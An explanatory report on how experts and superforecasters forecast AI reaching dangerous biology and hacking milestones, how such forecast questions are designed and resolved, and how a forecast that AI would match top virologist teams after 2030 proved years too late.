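# Expert forecasts of when AI would reach dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, and how they fared

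## What these forecasts are and why defenders need them

Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities are estimates of when AI will be able to do specific things that could help people cause serious harm, such as solving the practical problems of growing a virus in a laboratory or writing code that breaks into widely used software. Since 2022, researchers have collected these forecasts from biologists, computer security specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasting. Each forecast is about a milestone, a level of AI ability that the researchers define precisely enough for someone to check later whether AI has reached it. Governments and companies use the forecasts to judge how soon they need defences, and enough time has passed to compare some of the forecasts with what happened.

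### The systems and the tests

Most of the forecasts are about large language models, which are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to do things with language, such as answering questions, translating or writing code. Developers first train a model on billions or trillions of examples, from which it picks up general patterns, and then refine it with further training, for instance by rewarding correct answers (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Because developers don't write the abilities in by hand, they have to test a finished model to find out what it can do, and anyone who wants to know what next year's model will do has to forecast.

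A language model on its own only produces text or other output. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory and computer controls, and to software that lets it plan, act, look at the result and act again until it reaches a goal. Developers call this software scaffolding. It matters for forecasting because the same model can do more with better scaffolding. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that improving one model's scaffolding raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. A milestone defined in terms of "AI", with no mention of tools, is therefore a little ambiguous.

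Researchers measure models' abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that they can compare different systems, or a system and a person. In biology the tasks are often written questions. AISI's biology benchmark, for example, has over 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experimental design and laboratory technique. AISI gave the questions to both models and people with doctorates or equivalent experience, and uses the specialists' score as the expert baseline. When people write that AI performs "at expert level" in biology, they usually mean that a model has matched a baseline like this.

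"Expert level" can mean less than it seems to. Specialists scored 38% on AISI's biology questions, so a model could match them while getting most of the questions wrong. Matching them also wouldn't show that the model had practical laboratory skills. The standard also depends on whether the model is compared with a typical specialist, the best specialist or a team of specialists who may confer.

In computer security, testers more often set a practical task, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. They commonly describe its difficulty by the experience a person would need or the time a skilled person would take. AISI calls a task apprentice-level if it takes less than a year of experience and expert-level if it typically takes ten years or more. Measuring difficulty by time gives the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a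 stated success rate. A model with a time horizon of one hour at 80% succeeds four times in five on tasks that take an expert an hour. Some of the human times are estimates. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the testers had timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.

Test results can overstate or understate how dangerous a system is. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which systems tend to do better in controlled tests than in real use, partly because some models were trained on the test questions and partly because tests leave out the complications of real work. Makers of biological tests also leave some material out on purpose. The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on solving practical problems in virology experiments, contains no explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam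 Model Technical Report* (2026) gives one language model's score on this test and treats it as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI, by contrast, acknowledges that its hacking tests understate what models can do, because it limits how much text a model may process on each task to keep results comparable from year to year.

Because of this gap, some forecasts concern uplift rather than the abilities of models alone. Uplift is how much more a person can do with access to AI than with only the internet or other existing tools. To measure it, researchers give two groups the same task, one with an AI model and the other with only the internet, and compare the results. AISI has done this with non-experts who had to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Benchmark scores don't measure uplift, and Bengio and colleagues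 cite research in which a model's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how well people performed with its help. Forecasts that AI will match virologists on a test and that it will let a beginner do virology are therefore separate, and either may come true without the other.

### Asking people

Researchers can forecast when a milestone will arrive by extending a trend, for example in time horizons, or by asking people. An elicited forecast is a probability, quantity or date that researchers obtain by asking people under a set procedure. Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, trace the practice to the middle of the twentieth century and list the US Environmental Protection Agency and the UN's climate panel among its users. They say it is meant only to summarise limited knowledge, as a provisional basis for policies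 that cannot wait for conclusive research.

Expert elicitation follows a set procedure, unlike informally asking a few professors for their opinions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) follows a typical one. Many specialists have little practice estimating probabilities, so the organisers first give them short exercises and advice on forecasting. Each expert then makes an estimate alone, so that the most outspoken person doesn't sway the others. After the experts discuss their reasons, each gives a final best guess and an interval showing how unsure they are.

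Domain experts in such a study are people consulted for their knowledge of a subject, such as virology or computer security, regardless of their record as forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, recruited 46 of them for a survey on AI and epidemics. According to its summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, they included faculty of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and 78% had a doctorate.

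The institute put the same questions to 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The word comes from tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* recounts that the organisers took the top 2% of the first year's participants and put them together in teams. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) reported in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that these people stayed accurate over hundreds of questions, instead of slipping back towards the average as lucky winners do.

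It is unclear whether that skill carries over to virology or exploit writing. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of a specialist workshop, records the view that superforecasters could compete with specialists on some estimates, but also doubts that they could do so where the knowledge is very technical and new. A virologist, meanwhile, may know exactly why an experiment fails but have little idea how fast language models are improving, and the workshop's participants thought that few people know both subjects well.

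Researchers usually report the median forecast, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. One extreme answer barely moves the median, but it doesn't show how spread out the answers are. Suppose five people expect a milestone in 2027, 2028, 2031, 2045 and 2060. Their median is 2031. Five people who answer 2030, 2030, 2031, 2032 and 2032 have the same median, but a planner should worry much more about the first group's answers, because two of those five people expect the milestone by 2028.

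Real answers can vary just as widely. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, by 2040. One quarter of the experts gave a chance of 81% and another quarter gave 30%. A median would have fallen between the two figures and represented neither group's view.

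### Dates, probabilities and conditions

One survey question might be in what year AI will match a team of virologists, and another might be how likely this is by the end of 2030. The answers differ in kind, though both can be read from the same function. F(t) is the probability a person assigns to AI reaching the milestone by the end of year t. It rises with t but may never reach 1, since the person may think AI might never reach the milestone. The answer to the second question is F(2030), and the answer to the first is usually the year when F(t) passes one half.

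The two answers are points on the same curve, and neither gives the whole curve. Someone whose date is 2031 may also think there is a 25% chance by 2028. A survey that collects only the date misses that 25%, which may well be the most useful number for a person responsible for defences. A group's median date is also easy to misread. A median of 2031 means that half the respondents named that year or an earlier one, not that the group gives the milestone a 50% chance by 2031.

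In practice, people don't have a precise probability curve in mind, and the wording of a question affects their answers. Sarma and colleagues report that, in surveys of AI researchers, different framings of the same milestone shifted estimates by ten to fifteen years. Changing the milestone itself had a larger effect. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although many readers will think these mean much the same thing.

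A conditional forecast is a forecast of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, for instance, asked its respondents how likely a large human-caused epidemic would be in 2028 if AI had matched a top team of virologists. The answer to such a question says nothing about whether or when AI will do so. To get an overall risk one has to combine the two:

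P(epidemic) = P(epidemic | milestone) × P(milestone) + P(epidemic | no milestone) × P(no milestone)

In a hypothetical case, the yearly risk is 1% if AI has reached the milestone and 0.2% if it has not. A planner who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI has reached it will put the overall risk at 0.28%. If AI has already reached it, the planner's own figures imply a risk of 1%, more than three times as high. The overall estimate would then be far too low because the planner was wrong about timing, even if both conditional estimates were sound.

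Conditional questions can also help compare policies. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing only that an event has a 20% chance of happening gives a decision-maker little idea of whether a given action would change that chance. Asking for the risk with and without a safeguard gets closer to what the decision-maker needs.

### Why defenders need a date

Many of the defences take a long time to build. One is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Someone might order a dangerous virus in pieces, so the companies that make DNA check who the customer is and whether the requested sequence is suspicious. To make this work across the major economies, governments need laws, technical standards and a way to catch companies that do not comply. Speeding up software patching also takes time, because someone must find each flaw and write and test a fix, and then thousands of organisations must install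 it, often on machines they cannot easily switch off.

Defenders therefore have to begin before the threat exists. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders know of or anticipate a capability and when malicious people can make practical use of it. A good forecast lengthens this buffer by letting defenders start work before the capability exists. AISI tracks the pace of AI hacking ability partly to inform how governments prepare.

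Suppose a government needs three years (an illustrative figure) to set up DNA-order screening, and forecasters say AI will give attackers a certain dangerous ability at the start of 2033. The government plans to start work at the beginning of 2030 and finish just in time. If the forecast is five years too late, attackers have the ability at the start of 2028, two years before the work is due to begin. If nobody notices, the country is exposed for five years. If the government notices at once and starts that day, it still finishes only in 2031, so the country is exposed for the full three years it takes to set up screening. If the forecast were only one year too late, the country would be exposed for one year. If the ability instead arrives in 2038, the government has paid for screening five years before it needed it, which wastes money but leaves nobody exposed.

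Because of this lopsidedness, Sarma and colleagues advise that security policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They also present objections to relying too heavily on that argument. Speculative threats can take money and staff away from present ones, badly designed rules can hold back useful research, and an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending. Defenders could instead wait to act until somebody demonstrates the dangerous ability. That policy needs no forecast, but if a defence takes three years to build, they could be without it for up to three years after the threat appears. Most planners will want something in between, which requires roughly accurate dates.

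A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute gives some reason to doubt that defenders have the forecasts they need. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median respondent expected AI to match a top-performing team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting only after 2030. When the researchers then compared models with virologists on the test, they found that AI had already done so.

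## Writing a milestone question and choosing who answers it

Researchers could check the forecast about virologists because the survey tied it to a particular test and particular people. AI had to outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to reach the milestone, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. If the question had been when AI would be "as good as a virologist", people could still disagree about whether that had happened.

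### Five kinds of milestone

A score on a fixed test is the easiest milestone to check, since running the model may take only days. Running it is also fairly cheap. RE-Bench, for example, is a set of seven machine-learning research problems. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, a public survey about AI progress in the year ahead, put the cost of running one model on it at $1,300 and the cost of the best of eight attempts by human engineers at $10,000.

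Tests do not always stay fixed, though. The organisers planned for this with Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking contests, by specifying that only the tasks published in August 2024 would count. They had more trouble with OSWorld, which tests everyday computer use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that helped analyse the survey's results, notes that an update in July changed most of OSWorld's tasks and that a tenth of them rely on live data from the web. People who made forecasts in January were therefore predicting results on a somewhat different test from the one that models took in December.

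The number of attempts matters too. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 30% of the time on a single attempt will succeed 83% of the time if the best of five attempts counts. Binksmith and colleagues refused to count a score of 71.7% by OpenAI's model o3 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, because it came from the best of five attempts. A working engineer has no answer key for picking out the best of five repairs. They accepted a best-of-128 result on RE-Bench because the whole run cost less than the human attempts.

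A question about when AI will match a named group of people requires a human score as well as the model's. If nobody has measured one, the organisers must recruit specialists and set them the same tasks, which can take months and cost far more than running the model. The answer then depends on who the people are and how long they get. RE-Bench gives 0 for the code that everyone starts from and 1 for an expert's reference solution. The median engineer scored 0.05 in two hours and 0.66 in eight, while an engineer at the 90th percentile scored 0.20 and 1.22. The best AI score at the end of 2024 was 0.61, which was well above the 90th-percentile engineer's two-hour score but slightly below the median engineer's eight-hour score.

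The success rate of AI-assisted people in a trial is closer to what defenders want to know, but trials are slow and expensive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* discusses a 2025 trial, run by the organisation Active Site, that required 153 novices, eight weeks and laboratory materials. Developers have usually released newer models by the time the organisers have analysed the results, so a low success rate may be weak evidence of what people can do with the current ones.

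The writer of a question about a trial also has to specify whether the result is a ratio or a level. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how much the risk of an outbreak would rise if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. That could mean that the share of novices who succeed rises from 1% to 5% or from 10% to 50%, and the second would give many more people the skill. Some milestones depend on a trial that may never take place. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) asked about a world in which a study had found that AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write exceptionally powerful attack code in three months. To learn when that becomes true, someone would have to recruit a group of such hackers for three months.

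A question about a model's danger rating is settled when the developer publishes the rating. The developer evaluates the model, so the forecasters don't have to, but it also decides what the rating means. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording that developers use for cyberattacks. OpenAI's High level is based on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's threshold is based on how much extra harm would follow. A model could therefore cross the first without crossing the second. Anthropic first put off setting a cyber threshold and then, in February 2026, dropped the category. Companies also often rely on internal tests that outsiders cannot repeat.

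A forecast of a rating therefore combines the chance that a model will have the dangerous ability with the chance that the company would then say so. Someone who puts the first at 60% and the second at 50% should answer 30%. A reader who takes the 30% as a forecast of the ability will think it half as likely as the forecaster does. This concern is realistic, since Epoch AI found that many respondents to the 2025 survey expected companies to be reluctant to report high scores on hacking tests.

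Measured harm is the outcome people ultimately care about, but as a milestone it gives the least warning, because the damage has already happened by the time it is reached. A question about harm can also take decades to settle. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a question, running to the end of 2050, about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Shorter questions can use figures that an agency already collects, so they take little work to settle. The same survey included a question about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025.

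Reported losses cover only part of the harm, sometimes a small part. Anterola and colleagues compare the FBI's figure of $16.6 billion for 2024 with an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Reported losses can also rise because more victims complain, and an increase does not show that AI caused it. The data on individual attacks are worse. Halstead and Righetti examined published damage figures of $65 billion and $67 billion for two computer worms of the early 2000s and concluded that both were probably much too high. In their survey, they asked about the chance of a worm causing more than $10 billion in damage. They estimate that NotPetya, the worst worm by their account, caused about $10 billion in damage, so an exact repeat could fall above or below the threshold.

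### From a vague claim to a question

Take the claim that "AI will reach expert level in virology". A researcher at the start of 2025 might have turned it into this:

> By 31 December 2030, will an AI system answer a larger share of questions correctly on the original Virology Capabilities Test than the best of five teams of virologists? The system must answer the same questions as the team, including those with images, and gets one attempt at each. It may search the web if the team could. Testers must use a version without safeguards that block answers. An evaluator independent of the developer must publish the result by 30 June 2031. The milestone's date is the day the developer first gave anyone outside the company access to the system. If the original questions are no longer available, three people named in advance will choose the nearest substitute. If no system has passed, and nobody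 has tested one released in 2030, the answer is "unknown".

The word "original" is there because the VCT has changed. It began with 322 questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a full version with 279 questions but leaves out the 172 that require images. Experts scored 21.1% on the remaining 107, and the best model scored 56.4%. A forecast of "50% on the VCT" could be right on the 107 questions and wrong on the full test, or the other way round.

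By those figures, a model that scored 25% on the text questions would beat the average expert. The best of five teams is harder to beat, because members can pool what they know and the organisers pick the winner afterwards. The best of twenty teams would be harder still to beat, even if virologists in general were no better.

Whether a milestone question should specify testing with safeguards on or off depends on who will use the forecast. A commercial model may refuse to answer virology questions, and testers who mark each refusal as wrong will understate what the model can do. A government that worries about stolen models, or about models that anyone can download and alter, should want the score with safeguards off. One that worries only about ordinary customers of a commercial service might want them left on.

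Close results are worth planning for because, on 107 questions, a single answer is worth almost a percentage point, and chance alone typically moves a score near 50% by about five points. The question above counts any lead, however small. The organisers could instead require a lead too large to be luck, which would protect them from announcing a fluke but delay the announcement. I expect most planners would prefer the looser rule for a question meant to give early warning, perhaps with one repeat of the test.

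### How questions fail

At the end of 2024, Binksmith and colleagues asked whether OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, a model that scored High or above for persuasion before safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its risk framework with one that left out persuasion. The company said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The organisers voided the question because it could no longer be answered. The median forecast had been 40%, according to Epoch AI, and there is no way to tell whether that was a good forecast.

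The same change nearly voided a question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May 2025 the organisers said they would rule it ambiguous because the new framework defined its biology and chemistry category differently, but the final results give the answer as "yes". That reading is defensible, but forecasters could not have known which reading the organisers would choose. Two other ratings in the survey, for hacking and autonomy, were unaffected only because OpenAI's models had crossed those levels before April. The organisers could have specified in advance which successor category would count, or named an outside test to use if the company stopped publishing ratings.

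A question can also be clearly worded and still not cover what some readers want to know. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This correctly did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models, and the question stayed open. But a company that wanted to know when governments would start cutting off access to models would have had its answer within two days of the survey's close. Separate questions about restrictions before and after release would have served both kinds of reader.

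Sometimes the information given with a question is wrong. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%. They did not know that the US government's AI testing institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Anyone who added a year's progress to the supplied figure started ten percentage points too low.

The person who decides how the questions resolve may also have a stake in the results. Eli Lifland, who decided the outcomes and chose the scoring method for the 2025 survey, explains in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he had committed to staying anonymous on the survey's leaderboard. That removes the temptation to make rulings that would improve his public reputation. For a survey that will guide public spending, it would be safer still if the person deciding the outcomes had made no forecast.

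### Milestones that pass unseen

A test result shows that a model has reached a milestone by a certain date, but not when AI first reached it. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* included a comparison with virologists because the experts it surveyed had said that matching a top team would raise the risk of an epidemic. If they had thought the milestone unimportant, the comparison might have come much later, and the milestone would have seemed to arrive later too.

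If testers find that a model released in September falls short, skip the next few, and find that one released in April passes, the milestone was reached somewhere in those seven months. If they don't test the April model until December, the public learns of the result eight months after that model's release. Dating the milestone by the announcement then makes a forecast that was too late look more accurate than it was. Anyone checking forecasts should therefore record the announcement date and the release dates of the last model known to have failed and the first known to have passed.

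The same problem affects questions about the best score by a given date, because testers can report only the best score among the models they have tried. The RE-Bench question in the 2025 survey resolved at 1.13, the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if anyone had tested them. Whoever commissions a forecast can prevent much of this by paying at the outset for tests on a fixed schedule, such as once a quarter. They can also measure the human baseline and the current models before sending out the survey, so that nobody spends time forecasting something that has already happened.

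### Whom to ask, and how many

Superforecasters predicted the result of Active Site's trial more accurately than specialists in biosecurity and virology did. There is still a good case for also asking domain experts, because they can say which steps of an attack are hard, and for reporting the two groups' forecasts separately, because a large gap between them is worth investigating. It can also make sense to ask respondents only some of the questions. Halstead and Righetti asked theirs how capable and how willing various attackers were, but supplied the damage figures themselves because they thought these depended more on economics than on knowledge of computer security.

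Experts are hard to recruit. Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people, and 13 superforecasters and 8 experts took part in the first wave. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had 10 superforecasters and 8 experts in a pilot on whether AI might speed up its own development. The research organisation SaferAI invited 20 people to a pilot, and seven answered every question (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*). The researchers also excluded two experts' responses because those experts had misread what they were estimating.

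A few dozen experts give a much more reliable estimate of their profession's median forecast than four do. If four experts are a random draw from their profession, there is a one-in-eight chance (2 × ½⁴) that all four answers lie on the same side of the true median, in which case even the range from the earliest to the latest misses it. With a random draw of 46, the number of experts in the institute's epidemic survey, the interval from about the 17th-earliest answer to the 30th would contain the true median roughly 95% of the time.

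These calculations assume random selection, which few organisers achieve. Most use a convenience sample, meaning people who are easy to reach. This is quick, and for a pilot it may be the only affordable option. Halstead and Righetti warn that their sample may not represent the profession, and that some of their experts had already commented on drafts of the report. The 2025 survey's organisers reached its 421 respondents mainly through social media and a newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Surveying another thousand followers of the same accounts would have made that median more precise but no more representative.

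Payment helps get busy people to finish long surveys. Halstead and Righetti paid participants an average of about $700, or some $15,000 for the 21 people in the first wave. SaferAI offered $200 for a two-hour workshop. Paying for accuracy would give people a reason to think harder, but it works only for questions whose outcomes can be observed. When a survey asks what would happen if AI reached some level in a stated year, nobody can score the answers if AI doesn't reach it that year.

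### What people read, and how often they answer

Organisers often send respondents background reading, but any estimates in it can cause anchoring, where people's answers stay close to a number they have just seen. Halstead and Righetti sent a 16-page summary of their report with their own estimates removed. They later thought it would have been better to share everything, because respondents could then have used all the evidence and the reasons for any disagreement would have been clearer.

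Murray and colleagues instead gave experts a baseline in their pilot. They told them that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI, and asked how this would change with models of increasing ability. For the models of the time, the answers averaged between 30% and 35%. A shared baseline makes answers comparable, but it is hard to know how many of those experts would have said anything near 30% without one. Organisers who have time may do best to collect a first estimate, then show people the baseline and ask again.

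This is close to the Delphi method, in which respondents answer in several rounds and see anonymous feedback on the group's answers and reasons before they revise. SaferAI used a modified form called the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). In the pilot, each expert had seven and a half minutes to read about a hacking task and write down a probability, five minutes to discuss the group's answers, and two and a half minutes to revise. The researchers split people into small groups because some opinions tend to go unused in groups of more than five. They also put colleagues in different groups.

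The discussion was meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and make people question their reasoning, not to produce agreement. The researchers then combined the answers mathematically. Agreement can be misleading. After the Forecasting Research Institute showed forecasters the results of Active Site's trial and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk fell into a much narrower range. They may have learned from the trial, or only moved towards each other. Keeping the first-round answers at least lets readers see how much people changed their estimates.

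A single round takes less time, and fewer experts drop out. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 experts for SaferAI's larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine took part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, giving a best guess, a range and a reason for each of the 50 estimates, and then do a second round. Murray and colleagues say the process takes weeks or months.

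In a repeated panel, researchers question the same people at intervals. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which had reached its ninth wave by mid-2026. Repeated panels show whether forecasters change their minds as evidence comes in, provided that the people and the questions stay the same. In Halstead and Righetti's second wave, all 13 superforecasters returned but only four of the eight experts did, and the organisers lengthened the period the questions covered from three months to twelve. A change in the experts' median between waves could therefore have come from new evidence, the longer period or which experts dropped out. Comparing only the people who answered both times, on identically worded questions, would avoid most of this confusion.

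An important event can happen while a survey is open. OpenAI announced o3 during the 2025 survey, and the best reported score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, rose from 2% to 24%. The organisers had recorded when each forecast came in, so they could separate those made before the announcement from those made after it.

### AI models in place of experts

SaferAI had nine attack scenarios but only enough experts to cover one. To produce the thousands of remaining estimates, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. The model received the baseline figures, broke each hacking task into steps and gave an estimate with a range. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

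The researchers could compare the simulated experts with the real ones on the ransomware scenario. Their estimates of probabilities, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds, were within 6% of each other on average and never more than 15% apart. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compound because the risk model multiplies the quantities. If the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes and the damage per attack are all half as large, the total damage is one-eighth as large. The human estimates of the overall increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones.

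The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, as one might expect when one model plays all five roles. Adding them to a survey as five more respondents would make its median look more certain than it is. They sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions said that it could solve all the easier ones too. Matching human experts is also limited evidence of accuracy, since the humans may be wrong. The main advantage of simulated experts is speed, because a model can answer thousands of questions while a human expert is still working through 50. Organisers can use them to try out a questionnaire, or to find which of several hundred estimates most affect the total, so that their few human experts can spend their time on those.

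## Checking the forecast that AI would match virologists after 2030

The forecast that AI would match a top team of virologists only after 2030 comes from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which Bridget Williams, Luca Righetti, Josh Rosenberg and ten co-authors published in July 2025. The same study found that OpenAI's model o3 had matched such a team by April 2025, more than five and a half years earlier than forecast. How wrong the forecasters were to expect a later date depends on what the test measures and what they could have known about it when they answered.

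### What the respondents expected

The researchers surveyed the 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. They recruited laboratory faculty, think-tank staff, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (for researchers who engineer living organisms), and people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity. Of the 46 experts, 27 said they knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 only biosecurity and 8 only laboratory biology. The sample of biologists was not random, and people who go to workshops on AI and biosecurity probably follow AI more closely than most of their colleagues, so a random sample might well have given even later dates.

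In most of the survey, respondents estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change in each of thirteen scenarios in which AI had some new ability. In one scenario, AI outperformed the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. In another, it gave strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats. In others, it enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus.

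For the risk estimates, the researchers asked participants to suppose that AI had reached the level in question in the first three months of 2026. They also asked when participants actually expected this to happen. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that most experts thought the capabilities would probably arrive between 2030 and 2040, at least four years later than the risk question assumed.

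Most respondents would have been surprised to see AI match the team in April 2025. If someone at the start of 2025 gave even odds of this happening by the start of 2031, and assumed the same chance each month as long as it hadn't happened yet, they would have put the chance of it happening by mid-April 2025 at about 3%. With even odds by the start of 2040, the chance would have been a little over 1%. Real people's probabilities need not follow this pattern, and someone very unsure about AI progress could have said 10%.

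### How the test works

SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, developed the VCT with the Center for AI Safety. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the organisers recruited virologists, many at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. Each had at least a year of graduate research experience, and the average was almost six years. They wrote over 500 questions based on problems in their own experiments. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, and writers and reviewers didn't know each other's identities. The organisers also gave the questions to non-experts who could search the web, and removed any they could answer. Of the 322 questions left, 221 include an image.

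A typical question describes an experiment that has failed or produced an unclear result and asks what went wrong or what to do next. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher explains that the model has to work out which factors in the scenario are relevant. A similar question about baking would show a photograph of a collapsed loaf, describe the recipe and oven, and ask the baker to select every cause that applies from a list. People usually learn to diagnose such problems from colleagues or their own failures, and the organisers wanted to test this kind of knowledge.

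The questions can be open-ended, with answers graded against a rubric, or multiple-response, with answers chosen from a list. SecureBio's multiple-response format gives credit only for selecting all the correct answers, so someone who understands most of a problem may still score zero on it. Suppose each question lists five statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The virologist would get 22% of the questions right (0.74⁵). A model that judged 85% of the statements correctly would get 44% of the questions right, twice the virologist's score, although its accuracy on individual statements is only 11 percentage points higher.

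Those two scores are close to the real ones. Virologists averaged 22.1%, and o3 scored 43.8%. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that the virologists could use the internet. They answered only questions in areas they had named as their strengths, while o3 answered questions from the whole test. Because the question sets differed, SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on that person's own questions, and o3 beat 94% of the virologists.

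The experts' low scores surprised SecureBio. The official answer to each question is one that a few virologists agreed on, and individual virologists matched that consensus less often than the organisers had expected. SecureBio suggests that models may be better at predicting what a group of specialists would say because they learn from papers, online forums and patents across the whole field. Such predictions would be useful advice in most laboratories, but they don't show whether the model or the virologist is right when the virologist disagrees with the consensus. SecureBio also found a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the official answer, and it has begun to question how long experts' answers can serve as the standard.

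The organisers' choice of questions may also have favoured the models a little. They removed questions that people could answer by searching the web but, according to SecureBio, did not remove questions that models found easy. This probably widened the gap, though it is hard to say by how much because the people who did the filtering were not virologists.

On other tests of laboratory troubleshooting, models had not passed the experts by then. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people involved in the VCT, reports that o3 scored 78% on ProtocolQA, a test about common laboratory procedures, while human experts averaged 79%. On the harder BioLP-bench, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 34% and the experts 38%. If the survey had asked when AI would beat the best of five teams on either of these tests, that almost certainly would not have happened by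 April 2025. The forecasts might still have been much too late, but probably by less.

### Five teams of virologists

The median expert associated this milestone with a fivefold rise in the yearly risk of an epidemic. SecureBio had compared models only with individual virologists, so to check whether AI had reached the milestone, the researchers and SecureBio had five teams of virologists take the test. They used the best team's result as the standard, and o3 matched it.

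How much a team gains from pooling its members' knowledge depends on how well they can recognise a right answer. If three virologists each have a 22% chance of solving a question, independently of one another, there is a 53% chance that at least one of them solves it (1 − 0.78³). The team will score 53% if the others always recognise the right answer. If it accepts an answer only when at least two members reached it on their own, it will score 12%, worse than one virologist working alone. Real teams presumably fall in between, and they do better if their members have different specialities.

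Comparing a model with the best of the five teams raises the standard again. If the model and all five teams were equally good, only luck would separate their scores, and the model would have a one-in-six chance of coming first, ignoring ties. A model that matches the best team is therefore probably better than a typical team.

The survey asked when AI would *outperform* the top team, but the institute reports that o3 could *match* it. The researchers nevertheless write in their abstract that AI had crossed the threshold. A strict judge might have left the question open in April 2025 until a model clearly outperformed the team. Waiting would make little difference to the verdict on the forecast, because later models scored well above o3 and 2030 was still years away.

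### What the respondents could have known

AI may already have reached the milestone when people answered the survey, depending on whom it had to match. The first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which SecureBio says came out in February 2024, ten months before the survey began. Nobody knew this at the time, because SecureBio did not publish its results until April 2025. If the question had been about the *average* virologist, people would have been forecasting something that had already happened.

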